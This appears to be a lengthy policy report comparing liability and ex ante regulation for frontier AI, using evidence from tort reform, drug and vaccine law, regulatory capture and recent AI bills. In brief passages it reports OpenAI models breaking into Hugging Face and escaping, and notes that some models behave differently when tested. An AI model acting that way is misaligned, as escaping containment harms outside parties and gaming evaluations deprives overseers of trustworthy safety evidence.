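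| Damages reduced by the victim's insurance payments | 14,160 more | +4.7% | +3.6% |
| Jury may hear about the victim's insurance payments | 4,468 more | +2.4% | −1.2% |

With state trends included, only one effect is still significant at the 5% level, the increase in deaths after states let injurers deduct the victim's insurance payments from damages. An injurer may pay nothing under that reform, so deaths should rise if lawsuits discourage carelessness. Including state trends can hide a real effect that builds slowly, so the other reforms may have saved some lives. But the 24,000 figure is too fragile to support a general claim that reducing lawsuits reduces deaths.

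Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, report that accidental deaths fell after states restricted joint and several liability, and suggest that potential defendants took more care. Rubin and Shepherd found no clear effect from the same reform. Making AI companies jointly liable would help victims collect compensation, but if Carvell and colleagues are right, it could also give some companies less reason to be careful, since they might expect a richer company to pay.

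### Customers and strangers

A customer who knows that a product is dangerous will pay less for it or buy something else, so the manufacturer loses money even if nobody sues. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose in CT scans. Galasso and Luo found that after the publicity, patents for radiation safety more than doubled relative to other patents for the same kinds of device. Hospitals ordered fewer high-radiation scans but became more likely to upgrade their CT machines. Some manufacturers revived a technique that needed much less radiation, which they had left unused for years because it was slow and gave poorer images. Liability law had not changed, so customers' fear was probably the main reason for these changes.

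Buyers can push a company to make its product safer by paying more for a safer version, but outsiders whom the product might harm cannot. Suppose a flaw in an AI agent causes expected harm of $10 to the business that buys it and $90 to outsiders, and fixing it costs $30. A well-informed buyer will pay only $10 more for an agent without the flaw, so the developer won't fix it unless outsiders can sue or a regulator requires the fix.

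Lawsuits are also an expensive way to protect customers. Rubin and Shepherd point out that customers pay for future damages in advance, through higher prices, and that only 22 cents of each dollar spent on the tort system went to compensating victims for economic losses. A well-informed customer might prefer a cheaper product with less right to sue. This argument doesn't apply to third parties, who never agreed to the price or the risk.

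Road deaths fit this distinction because drivers usually have no contract with the people they hit. *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd 2006) links the tort reforms of 1980–2000 to about 7,500 more deaths, although some of the reforms reduced deaths. Pollution provides better evidence, since subsidiaries' plants released more toxic waste after the *Bestfoods* decision protected their parent companies from liability.

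The studies of aircraft and medical devices are therefore most relevant to harm to AI companies' own customers. They are weak evidence against liability for harm from an escaped AI agent, or from a biological weapon that someone makes with a model's help. Some customers also need more protection than prices provide. A hospital can compare the error rates of two diagnostic systems, but a 14-year-old is unlikely to know how a chatbot might harm them.

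### French companies with 49 employees

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen's *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* studies French labour rules that become much stricter once a company has 50 employees. The company must then, among other things, create a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. This gives a company with 49 employees a reason to avoid innovations that would make it grow.

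The share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold. Growing demand in export markets normally leads companies to innovate more, but this response is weaker among companies just below the threshold. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation in the whole economy by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The drop near the threshold is visible in the data, but the national estimates depend on the economists' model. A full assessment would also count the benefits to workers.

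The French rules reduced only minor innovations. A small improvement may not be worth the cost of crossing the size threshold, but a breakthrough still is. This is mildly reassuring for AI, where the most valuable advances are large ones. But the French rules raise the cost of being bigger without requiring permission to sell a product. A licensing system would require that permission and could delay a breakthrough, as drug approval sometimes does.

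AI laws have thresholds too. California's SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and counts a developer as frontier only if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer might train a model just below the computing threshold, but it is very unlikely to turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework. Too few companies are near either threshold for anyone to repeat the French test.

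### What AI companies have changed so far

AI companies' claims about the effects of laws are often predictions. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so this prediction can't be checked. The medical device industry's trade association has similarly complained that lawsuits reduce innovation, but Galasso and Luo found that the reduction was limited to the types of device involved in the suits.

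Some AI companies changed their products after being sued. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, was facing suits from parents who blamed it for their children's deaths or self-harm. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old sued the company over his suicide.

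It is hard to know how much the lawsuits caused these changes. Character.AI also mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, and Senator Hawley and a colleague had proposed banning AI companions for minors the day before the company's announcement. OpenAI said it had already begun working on its changes. The cause is clearer when a settlement requires the change, as with the daily time limits for children that Meta accepted for its social media.

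Rules have also led companies to withhold products. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, bars people and companies based in the EU from using its multimodal models directly. This is better evidence than a forecast, because Meta gave up potential users. However, much of the dispute was about data protection, and the rules did not prevent the innovation, since Meta still developed the models and released them elsewhere.

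None of these cases shows whether legal exposure makes a catastrophe less likely. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since the July break-in, which would be more relevant evidence. But it had reason to do so even without the law, since an escaped model is bad for business, and California did not sue until November. Fear of a suit may have contributed, but only the company's internal records could show how much.

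### What company data could settle

The device studies are good evidence that lawsuits can delay new products, and the implant study shows that they can drive away important suppliers. No study here shows that liability generally reduces innovation, and Viscusi and Moore found that ordinary levels of liability increase it. The evidence on safety is more mixed, and none of it measures how either liability or regulation affects frontier AI.

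AI companies could fill part of this gap with records they probably already keep. Researchers would want to know when each model was technically ready, when the company released it, and who asked for any delay. Emails and meeting notes from the time would be more reliable than the company's later explanations. Spending on safety research before and after a new law would show whether the company responded by looking for better safeguards or by withdrawing products.

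Researchers would also need to know how much people use each model. Suppose a law takes effect and reported incidents fall from 100 to 80 a year, but use falls by 30%. Incidents per use have then risen by 14%, so each use is more dangerous even though total harm is lower. The device researchers lacked usage data, so they couldn't be sure that the newer devices were safer.

Comparing American states will be difficult because a developer usually sells the same model in all of them. A law that covered only some products would help. If Congress passed the CLAIM Act, for example, researchers could compare AI agents with chatbots that take no actions of their own, before and after the law.

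Publishing incident data could lead to more lawsuits. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA kept 5.8 million reports of problems with medical devices out of its public database. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits became more likely as public reports accumulated, but not as hidden reports did. An AI company that expects the same will be reluctant to publish its incidents voluntarily. A regulator could require the data and give researchers confidential access, but victims would then lack information that might help them sue.

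## Drugs and vaccines: approval, lawsuits and no-fault compensation

In the United States, a company needs the government's permission to sell a new medicine, and patients can often sue the company even after approval. For vaccines, Congress replaced most lawsuits with a compensation fund in 1986. Some people want to copy one or both of these arrangements for AI.

### How the FDA approves a drug

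The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* describes the usual route to market. A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals. It sends the FDA the results with a plan for testing people, and may begin the trials after 30 days unless the agency objects. Phase I trials look for safe doses and immediate side effects in a few volunteers. Phases II and III use larger groups of people with the disease to test whether the drug works. FDA staff then review the trial data, the factory and the proposed label, and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the stated use. The law requires "substantial evidence", which the FDA has generally taken to mean at least two well-controlled trials. A standard review takes about ten months.

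Trials can miss rare side effects. If a side effect affects 1 in 10,000 users, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including at least one case. Companies must therefore report side effects after approval, and the FDA can require more studies, change the label or restrict who gets the drug.

Congress built this system after disasters. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a chemical relative of antifreeze. Its laboratory checked only flavour, appearance and smell, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models. The product killed 107 people (Meadows, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, 2006). In 1938 Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it, although approval was automatic if the FDA didn't act in time.

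The second disaster happened mostly abroad. Thalidomide, a sleeping pill, caused deformities in more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. It never went on sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety data. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and made companies prove that their drugs worked. This was an odd response, because thalidomide did work as a sleeping pill and the problem was its safety. The Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who believed that the 1962 rules would not have kept it off the market. If they are right, Kelsey's persistence protected Americans more than the new requirements would have.

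### Peltzman's missing drugs

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much the 1962 law had reduced the number of new drugs. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs a year with new active ingredients between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman modelled the earlier figures from the size of the drug market, then used the model to predict that companies would have introduced 41 a year without the law, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a web page critical of the agency. He attributed the whole difference between the predicted and actual figures, about 25 drugs a year, to the law.

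Peltzman also looked for benefits from the law. He reasoned that doctors would soon stop prescribing drugs that didn't work, so if the law had kept many such drugs off the market, sales of new drugs should have held up better after 1962 than before. He found little sign of this, and concluded that the law hurt patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on medicines would.

The fall had other possible causes. Thalidomide had frightened companies and doctors, and chemists may have used up the easier discoveries of the 1950s. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, which had looser rules, though the decline there was smaller, so the American law probably caused only part of the fall. Peltzman's count also gives a slight variation on an old drug the same weight as a breakthrough. Doctors were also poor judges of which drugs worked. When the FDA re-examined drugs from before 1962, it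 found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

His general point, that slow approval can cause deaths, has held up better than his figure. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

### Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 as easier on the stomach than older drugs. The next year, a trial found 20 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx and 4 among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients against heart attacks. Merck and the FDA did not agree on a new label until April 2002. In September 2004 another Merck trial, this time against a placebo, showed that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and the company withdrew it. About 20 million Americans had taken it. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that it had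 caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose 65-year-old patient had one would not suspect a painkiller. The danger could have been detected only by comparing large groups of patients, and Merck had little reason to hurry such a study.

Most of the Vioxx lawsuits came after Merck had withdrawn the drug, so they weren't what took it off the market, but they did win compensation for victims. Merck won most of the cases that reached a jury, then agreed in 2007 to settle tens of thousands of claims for $4.85 billion, about two years of Vioxx sales.

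The lawsuits also gave researchers access to Merck's internal documents. In 2008 Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal used them to show that by April 2001 Merck's own analysis of two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems had found about three times as many deaths on Vioxx as on placebo. Merck later gave the FDA a narrower analysis that made the increase look smaller. Merck disputed their account. Although the FDA ran the strictest approval system in American consumer law, it still depended on the company for its data, and an AI regulator would depend on AI companies in the same way.

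### Whether approval blocks a lawsuit

FDA approval of the Vioxx label did not stop patients from suing Merck, though approval would have blocked such lawsuits for other products. Preemption works differently for three products that patients may see as much the same.

| Product | Supreme Court case | Can a patient sue over a weak warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Device that passed the FDA's strictest review | *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) | No, if the company used the approved warning |
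| Brand-name drug | *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) | Yes, unless the FDA would have refused a stronger one |
| Generic drug | *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) | No, if the company copied the brand's label |

Charles Riegel was hurt when a balloon catheter burst in his artery. A 1976 federal law on medical devices, much like the pesticide clause in the Monsanto case, bars states from setting safety requirements that differ from or add to federal ones. The Court held that a jury verdict for Riegel would be such a requirement. Patients can still sue a device company that broke the FDA's rules.

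The drug laws contain no such clause for prescription drugs. Diana Levine lost part of an arm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug. The label warned of the danger but didn't rule out the injection method the clinic used. Wyeth argued that it could not obey both the FDA and a Vermont jury. The Court disagreed, because FDA rules let a brand-name company strengthen a warning before the agency approves the change.

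Generic companies don't have that option, because their labels must match the brand's. Gladys Mensing developed a movement disorder after taking a generic stomach drug, and the Court held that the drug's maker could not lawfully have added the warning she wanted. The majority conceded that the difference from Levine's case "makes little sense" from her perspective. A patient's right to sue can therefore depend on whether the pharmacist dispenses the brand-name drug or a generic, and generics fill about nine in ten American prescriptions.

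*Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) was brought by more than 500 patients who broke their thigh bones while taking Fosamax, an osteoporosis drug. The FDA had once rejected a fracture warning that Merck proposed. The Court held that a judge, not a jury, decides whether the FDA would have refused a warning. To win, the company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the agency refused it. This condition is sensible because it gives a company that wants protection a reason to tell the regulator what it knows.

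The different answers come from the wording of laws that Congress passed decades apart and from who may change a label, not from any judgement about which patients most need lawsuits. An AI approval law could produce similar unintended differences. Victims could argue, like Levine, that a developer should have added safeguards if the law let it do so without permission. But if every change needed permission, the developer could argue, like the generic companies, that it had no lawful way to make its model safer.

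A state can also make approval a defence. From 1996 Michigan protected drug companies from product liability suits if the FDA had approved the drug and its label. The law kept Michigan residents from suing over Vioxx, and in 2011 a state court held that it also blocked Michigan's own attempt to recover what it had spent on the drug. The law made an exception for companies that deceived the FDA, but a federal appeals court held that patients could use it only if the FDA itself had found fraud. No other state went as far. Michigan repealed the immunity in December 2023.

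### The vaccine fund

In the early 1980s, large numbers of parents who believed the whooping cough vaccine had injured their children began to sue. Two of the three American manufacturers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough stopped selling it. The third estimated its possible liability at 200 times its yearly sales. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) reports that the companies that stayed in the market raised their prices, and Congress worried about the supply of childhood vaccines.

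Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) sets out how a claim works:

- The victim files against the government, not the manufacturer, and doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.
- A table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If the injury fits, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the victim has to prove causation.
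- One of eight special masters, who work much like judges, decides the claim.
- The money comes from a tax of $0.75 on each dose. A victim who accepts an award gives up the right to sue, while one who rejects it can still go to court.

The table now covers 14 injuries and 16 types of vaccine. By September 2025 the programme had made 12,409 payments worth $4.89 billion and found 48% of decided claims eligible for compensation. Between 2006 and 2024 it compensated fewer than two claims per million doses.

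The Act also limits what victims can argue in court. Hannah Bruesewitz had seizures after a whooping cough vaccine in 1992. A special master rejected her claim, and her parents sued the manufacturer for not selling a safer design. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held by six votes to two that the Act bars all such design claims. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that nobody would then make manufacturers improve their vaccines. Her worry has some force, since the tax does not depend on how safe a vaccine is. The pressure to improve vaccines has to come from the FDA, doctors' recommendations and competition instead.

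### The weaker scheme for Covid-19 vaccines

Covid-19 vaccines fall under a separate programme for emergency products. The 2005 law behind it gives manufacturers immunity from liability except for wilful misconduct. The table combines KFF's figures with the filing deadlines in Claims Journal's *RFK Jr. Vows Overhaul of Lawsuit-Sparing Vaccine Injury Program* (2025).

| | Routine vaccines | Emergency products, including Covid-19 vaccines |
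|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Special masters, with appeal to the courts | Health department staff, with no appeal to a court |
| Time to file | Three years | One year |
| Victim's legal fees | Usually paid | Not paid |
| Source of money | Tax on each dose | Yearly funding from Congress |
| Share of decided claims found eligible | 48% | 1.8% |
| Total paid | $4.89 billion | About $13 million |

By March 2026 the emergency programme had decided 6,827 claims over Covid-19 vaccines and found 95 eligible. Weak claims may explain some of the rejections, because the vaccines were so widely disputed. But the programme also requires stronger proof and has no injury table for Covid-19. According to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*, the health department planned to propose one in November 2026, nearly six years after the first vaccinations.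 Congress would have to pass a tax on the vaccines to move them into the main programme. The *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July 2026, would let people who received the vaccines claim there.

The main programme is under political pressure too. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, promised in July 2025 to overhaul it. His allies want to add as many as 300 conditions to the table. In May 2026 a group of legal scholars urged him to reject a petition to add hundreds of new injuries, saying its evidence fell far short of justifying them (George Washington University's *Public Health Law and Policy Experts Urge Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr* (2026)). In October he started a wider effort to document health problems after vaccination, which includes a new clinic, according to The Jerusalem Post's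 *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*.

KFF reports that critics of these plans fear that adding a condition as common as autism, which research has not linked to vaccines, could bankrupt the fund. Any change to the table must go through an expert commission and a 180-day public comment period, and opponents can challenge it in court.

### Drug-style approval for AI models

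In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were studying a process to release AI models after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). But the order President Trump signed in June asks only for voluntary review. It gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release, down from 90 in an earlier version (Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026)).

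Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, had already argued that the draft did not deserve the comparison to the FDA. The draft expressly ruled out a licensing requirement and gave the testing to the National Security Agency, whose evaluations would be secret. The FDA is a civilian agency that takes public comments on its rules and must defend its decisions in court.

*Certified Safe* proposes a system much closer to real approval, though it borrows more from aircraft regulation than from drug regulation. A developer would need permission before training any model above a computing threshold. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would specify where and how the developer could deploy it. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet has a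 complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for testing them. Drug regulators base their decisions mostly on these two things.

A drug trial measures an outcome that matters to patients, such as heart attacks over two years, in people with a particular disease. A frontier model has no single use, and most AI evaluations measure a capability that may lead to harm, such as answering questions about viruses, rather than the harm itself. The FDA sometimes accepts indirect evidence too. It can approve a cancer drug because tumours shrink, on condition that the company later confirms that patients benefit. An AI regulator could approve models provisionally in the same way, but confirming that a model does not help terrorists would mean waiting to see whether an attack happens. Some models can also behave differently because they are being tested, which a drug can't do.

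Drugs stay the same after approval, whereas a developer may update an AI model every few weeks. For medical AI, the FDA lets companies get advance approval for a plan of future changes. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes how a hospital can manage such tools. Each model needs a label stating its intended use, known failures and date of last validation, and it first runs without showing doctors its results. This approach is practical for a program that reads heart scans but would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because its next version may have abilities that nobody listed in the plan.

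Even in medicine, monitoring after release is weak. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. AI developers could do better than drug companies, because they can see how people use models that run on their own servers. They can also withdraw those models within minutes, whereas patients still had Vioxx at home after it was withdrawn.

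The best reason to copy drug law is that it puts the burden of proof on the company, but copying its timing would be the worst mistake. The FDA can wait for the finished product because a drug in a laboratory endangers few people outside it. AI models can do harm while they are still being tested, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face, so *Certified Safe* rightly proposes that regulation begin before training.

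### A compensation fund for AI victims

The law professor Tracy Pearl proposed in 2018 that victims of driverless car crashes should claim from a fund modelled partly on the vaccine programme. A fund suits car crashes well because the injuries are familiar, hospitals record them, and insurers know what they cost. A fund could also pay when an AI agent deletes a customer's files or empties a bank account, if logs record what the agent did.

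An injury table handles slow or disputed harms badly, because it works only if most people with a listed injury got it from the product. Suppose 20 million teenagers use chatbots and 15% of them would become depressed anyway. If the table presumed that chatbots caused their depression, the fund would owe $30 billion at $10,000 a case, even if chatbots had caused none of it. Without the presumption, each teenager would have to prove causation, the requirement that makes lawsuits so hard to win now. Kennedy's dispute over the vaccine table suggests that an AI table would attract heavy lobbying.

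A flat charge per user would also weaken deterrence, as flat fees did for fuel tanks. The fund could instead base each developer's charge on claims over harm from its own models, or recover money from developers that had been careless.

There is also little reason to offer AI developers the immunity that vaccine companies got. Congress granted it because manufacturers were leaving the market, and because vaccines slow the spread of disease and so protect even people who don't take them. Frontier AI may also have large benefits for people who don't use it, but lawsuits have not driven its developers out of business. A compensation fund could pay victims quickly and still let them sue for the rest of their losses. But it could not replace the financial assurance needed for a catastrophe, since the vaccine fund's entire balance of $4.66 billion would cover only about 5% of the damages from Fukushima.

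## Regulatory capture, delay and what AI companies ask for

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate to license the most capable AI models. Three years later the company backed a bill that would have protected developers from lawsuits over catastrophes. Critics of regulation expect this kind of lobbying to produce rules that serve the industry. Liability law could end up serving the industry too, because companies also lobby over who can sue them.

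### How to tell whether an agency is captured

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it regulates. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that this is the norm. Governments can give companies money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. A few companies each gain a lot from such favours, while millions of customers each lose too little to organise against them. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline since Congress created it in 1938.

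Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think people allege capture too easily. They want three kinds of evidence:

- A reasonable account of what the public interest required, which facts could prove wrong.
- A shift in policy away from that and toward what the industry wanted.
- Deliberate action by the industry that was effective enough to have plausibly caused the shift.

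They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm. Weak capture is a reason to reform an agency rather than abolish it.

A company's support for a law proves little about its motives. A frontier developer might want licensing because it would keep out rivals or because the developer fears what it is building.

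Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen of the experts mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems officials discuss), thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of the information that reaches officials. The experts worried mainly that the industry would get no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. This is nearly the opposite of Stigler's airline example, in which companies used strict rules to keep competitors out. The interviews are evidence of what well-placed people believe, but they cannot show that lobbying changed a particular law.

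### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to do much of the checking. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes describes a survey Boeing ran among these employees in 2016. Of those who answered, 39% had felt undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. During development Boeing made the plane's MCAS software much more powerful, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know this, and they let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.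 Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator training, so it had money at stake in that decision. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

The FAA's failure over the Boeing 737 MAX looks partly like capture, since the industry had lobbied for the agency to delegate more safety work to manufacturers and Congress had expanded that delegation. Deception also played a part. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. The case doesn't show strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulator. American passenger airlines had not had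 a fatal crash since 2009, and few people would prefer to fly without the FAA. Liability didn't prevent the 737 MAX crashes either, although Boeing could afford to pay damages and the victims' families knew whom to sue.

An AI regulator would probably depend on developers' staff even more. As a partial remedy, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Unlike Boeing's checkers, these evaluators would not depend on the company for their careers. Amodei cites supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but they may be prone to capture too. When the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision after the 2008 crisis, one person told him they had seen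 capture set in within three weeks on the job.

### Delay and small competitors

Regulators can delay safe products, as in the dispute over Peltzman's missing drugs, and they are slow to write rules. In 2012, the Government Accountability Office found that the federal workplace safety agency had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. Illinois moved faster and passed a frontier AI law in 2026, but many of the duties don't begin until 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

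Delay is a better argument against detailed technical rules than against regulation in general. A duty to report incidents, or a power to stop a dangerous test, does not need rewriting for each new model. Relying on lawsuits would not avoid delay either, because a claim can take years to reach judgment.

Rules can also protect large companies from small ones. The best-known evidence comes from the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which regulators began to enforce in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 websites used (*Privacy and Market Concentration*, 2023). A week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, which raised an index of market concentration by 17%. The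 increase came mostly from companies owned by Google and Facebook gaining share.

By the end of 2018, websites' overall use of suppliers and market concentration had returned to their earlier levels. The effect lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. Part of the initial fall in the use of suppliers was also an aim of the law, since it meant fewer companies were collecting people's data.

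A fixed compliance cost burdens small AI companies more than large ones. If complying with a law costs every developer $5 million a year, that is 0.025% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Exempting small companies removes this disadvantage, but it also lets a small company with a dangerous model escape the rules. In a post that The Code archived, Amodei pointed to the exemption for smaller companies in California's SB 53 and said Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Liability can also burden small companies more, as when Texas made oil producers post bonds and many of the smallest left the industry.

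### Safeguards, and how companies weaken liability

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding for AI research, disclosure and ethics rules, and better access for groups outside the industry. An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that changing who pays auditors would help too. Factories there chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random to some of the factories, pay them from a common fund and recheck part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. An AI law could copy all three changes cheaply because it would cover few developers.

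An industry can capture one agency but not the whole court system, because there are thousands of judges and jurors serve only once. But companies can change the law that courts apply. In 2005, after dozens of cities had sued gun makers, Congress barred most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over crimes others commit with their products. Many of the state limits on damages that Rubin and Shepherd studied also followed campaigns by businesses and insurers.

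Companies can also keep customers out of court. Vincent and Liza Concepcion complained that AT&T had charged them $30.22 in sales tax on phones it advertised as free. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court let the company enforce a contract clause that required private arbitration and ruled out class actions, even though few people will pursue $30 alone. OpenAI's terms for American consumers also include an arbitration clause. These clauses do not bind people who never agreed to them, so they weaken liability for harm to customers much more than liability for a catastrophe.

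Companies sometimes influence who judges their cases. A West Virginia jury ordered the coal company Massey to pay $50 million. While the company was preparing its appeal, its chief executive spent $3 million to help Brent Benjamin win a seat on the state's supreme court. Benjamin then joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the verdict. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that he should have stepped aside.

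Capture is a reason to distrust both liability and ex ante regulation. Using them together gives some protection, because a company would need to weaken both the agency and tort law. A law that makes regulatory approval a defence to lawsuits removes that protection, since capturing the agency would then be enough.

### From licensing to SB 1047

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he favoured creating an agency to license AI models above a certain capability level, with the power to withdraw licences from companies that broke safety standards. He warned that the industry could cause significant harm to the world, but said he did not want the rules to burden small companies. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

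SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more. Early versions would also have created a new state agency and let the attorney general sue over poor safety practices before anyone was hurt.

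The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would make developers responsible for what other people did with modified copies of their open models, which would discourage open release and hurt start-ups. OpenAI wanted Congress, not the states, to regulate frontier AI safety. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, supported the bill.

In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it to drop the new agency and most enforcement before harm, and instead hold companies responsible if they caused a catastrophe and their safety plans had been inadequate. The legislature made many of these changes. Anthropic then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 because it singled out models by size rather than by whether people used them in risky settings,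 and because he thought it could give the public a false sense of security.

Both sides exaggerated how much SB 1047 would change liability. Victims could already sue a careless developer, and the final bill gave them no new right to damages. It would have helped them mainly by making developers publish safety plans that a jury could read. The state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation that caused harm, or $10 million for a model at the $100 million threshold.

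eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports that Wiener himself said his next bill, SB 53, moved away from liability and toward transparency. Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse it, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic said it supported the bill because it required disclosure instead of prescribing technical measures, and because AI would advance before Washington agreed on a federal law. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed comparable federal or European arrangements as complying with California's rules, and did not endorse SB 53 before he signed it.

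Investors and executives also put money into elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the main funders of Leading the Future, a political committee that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It argues for one national framework because it says differing state laws slow innovation and help China. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These groups fought over state laws partly because Congress had left them in place. Congress rejected a ten-year moratorium on such laws in 2025, and a later attempt to add preemption to a defence bill also failed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

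### The Illinois dispute

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in Illinois on 4 February 2026. The bill would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage (PPC Land, 2026). The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing something largely on its own that would be a crime if a human did it. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations or $100 million to train.

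A developer would get this protection if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model. It could black out trade secrets in both documents. Alternatively, it could agree to follow the EU's safety requirements for the most powerful models or let a federal agency test its models. The whole law would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

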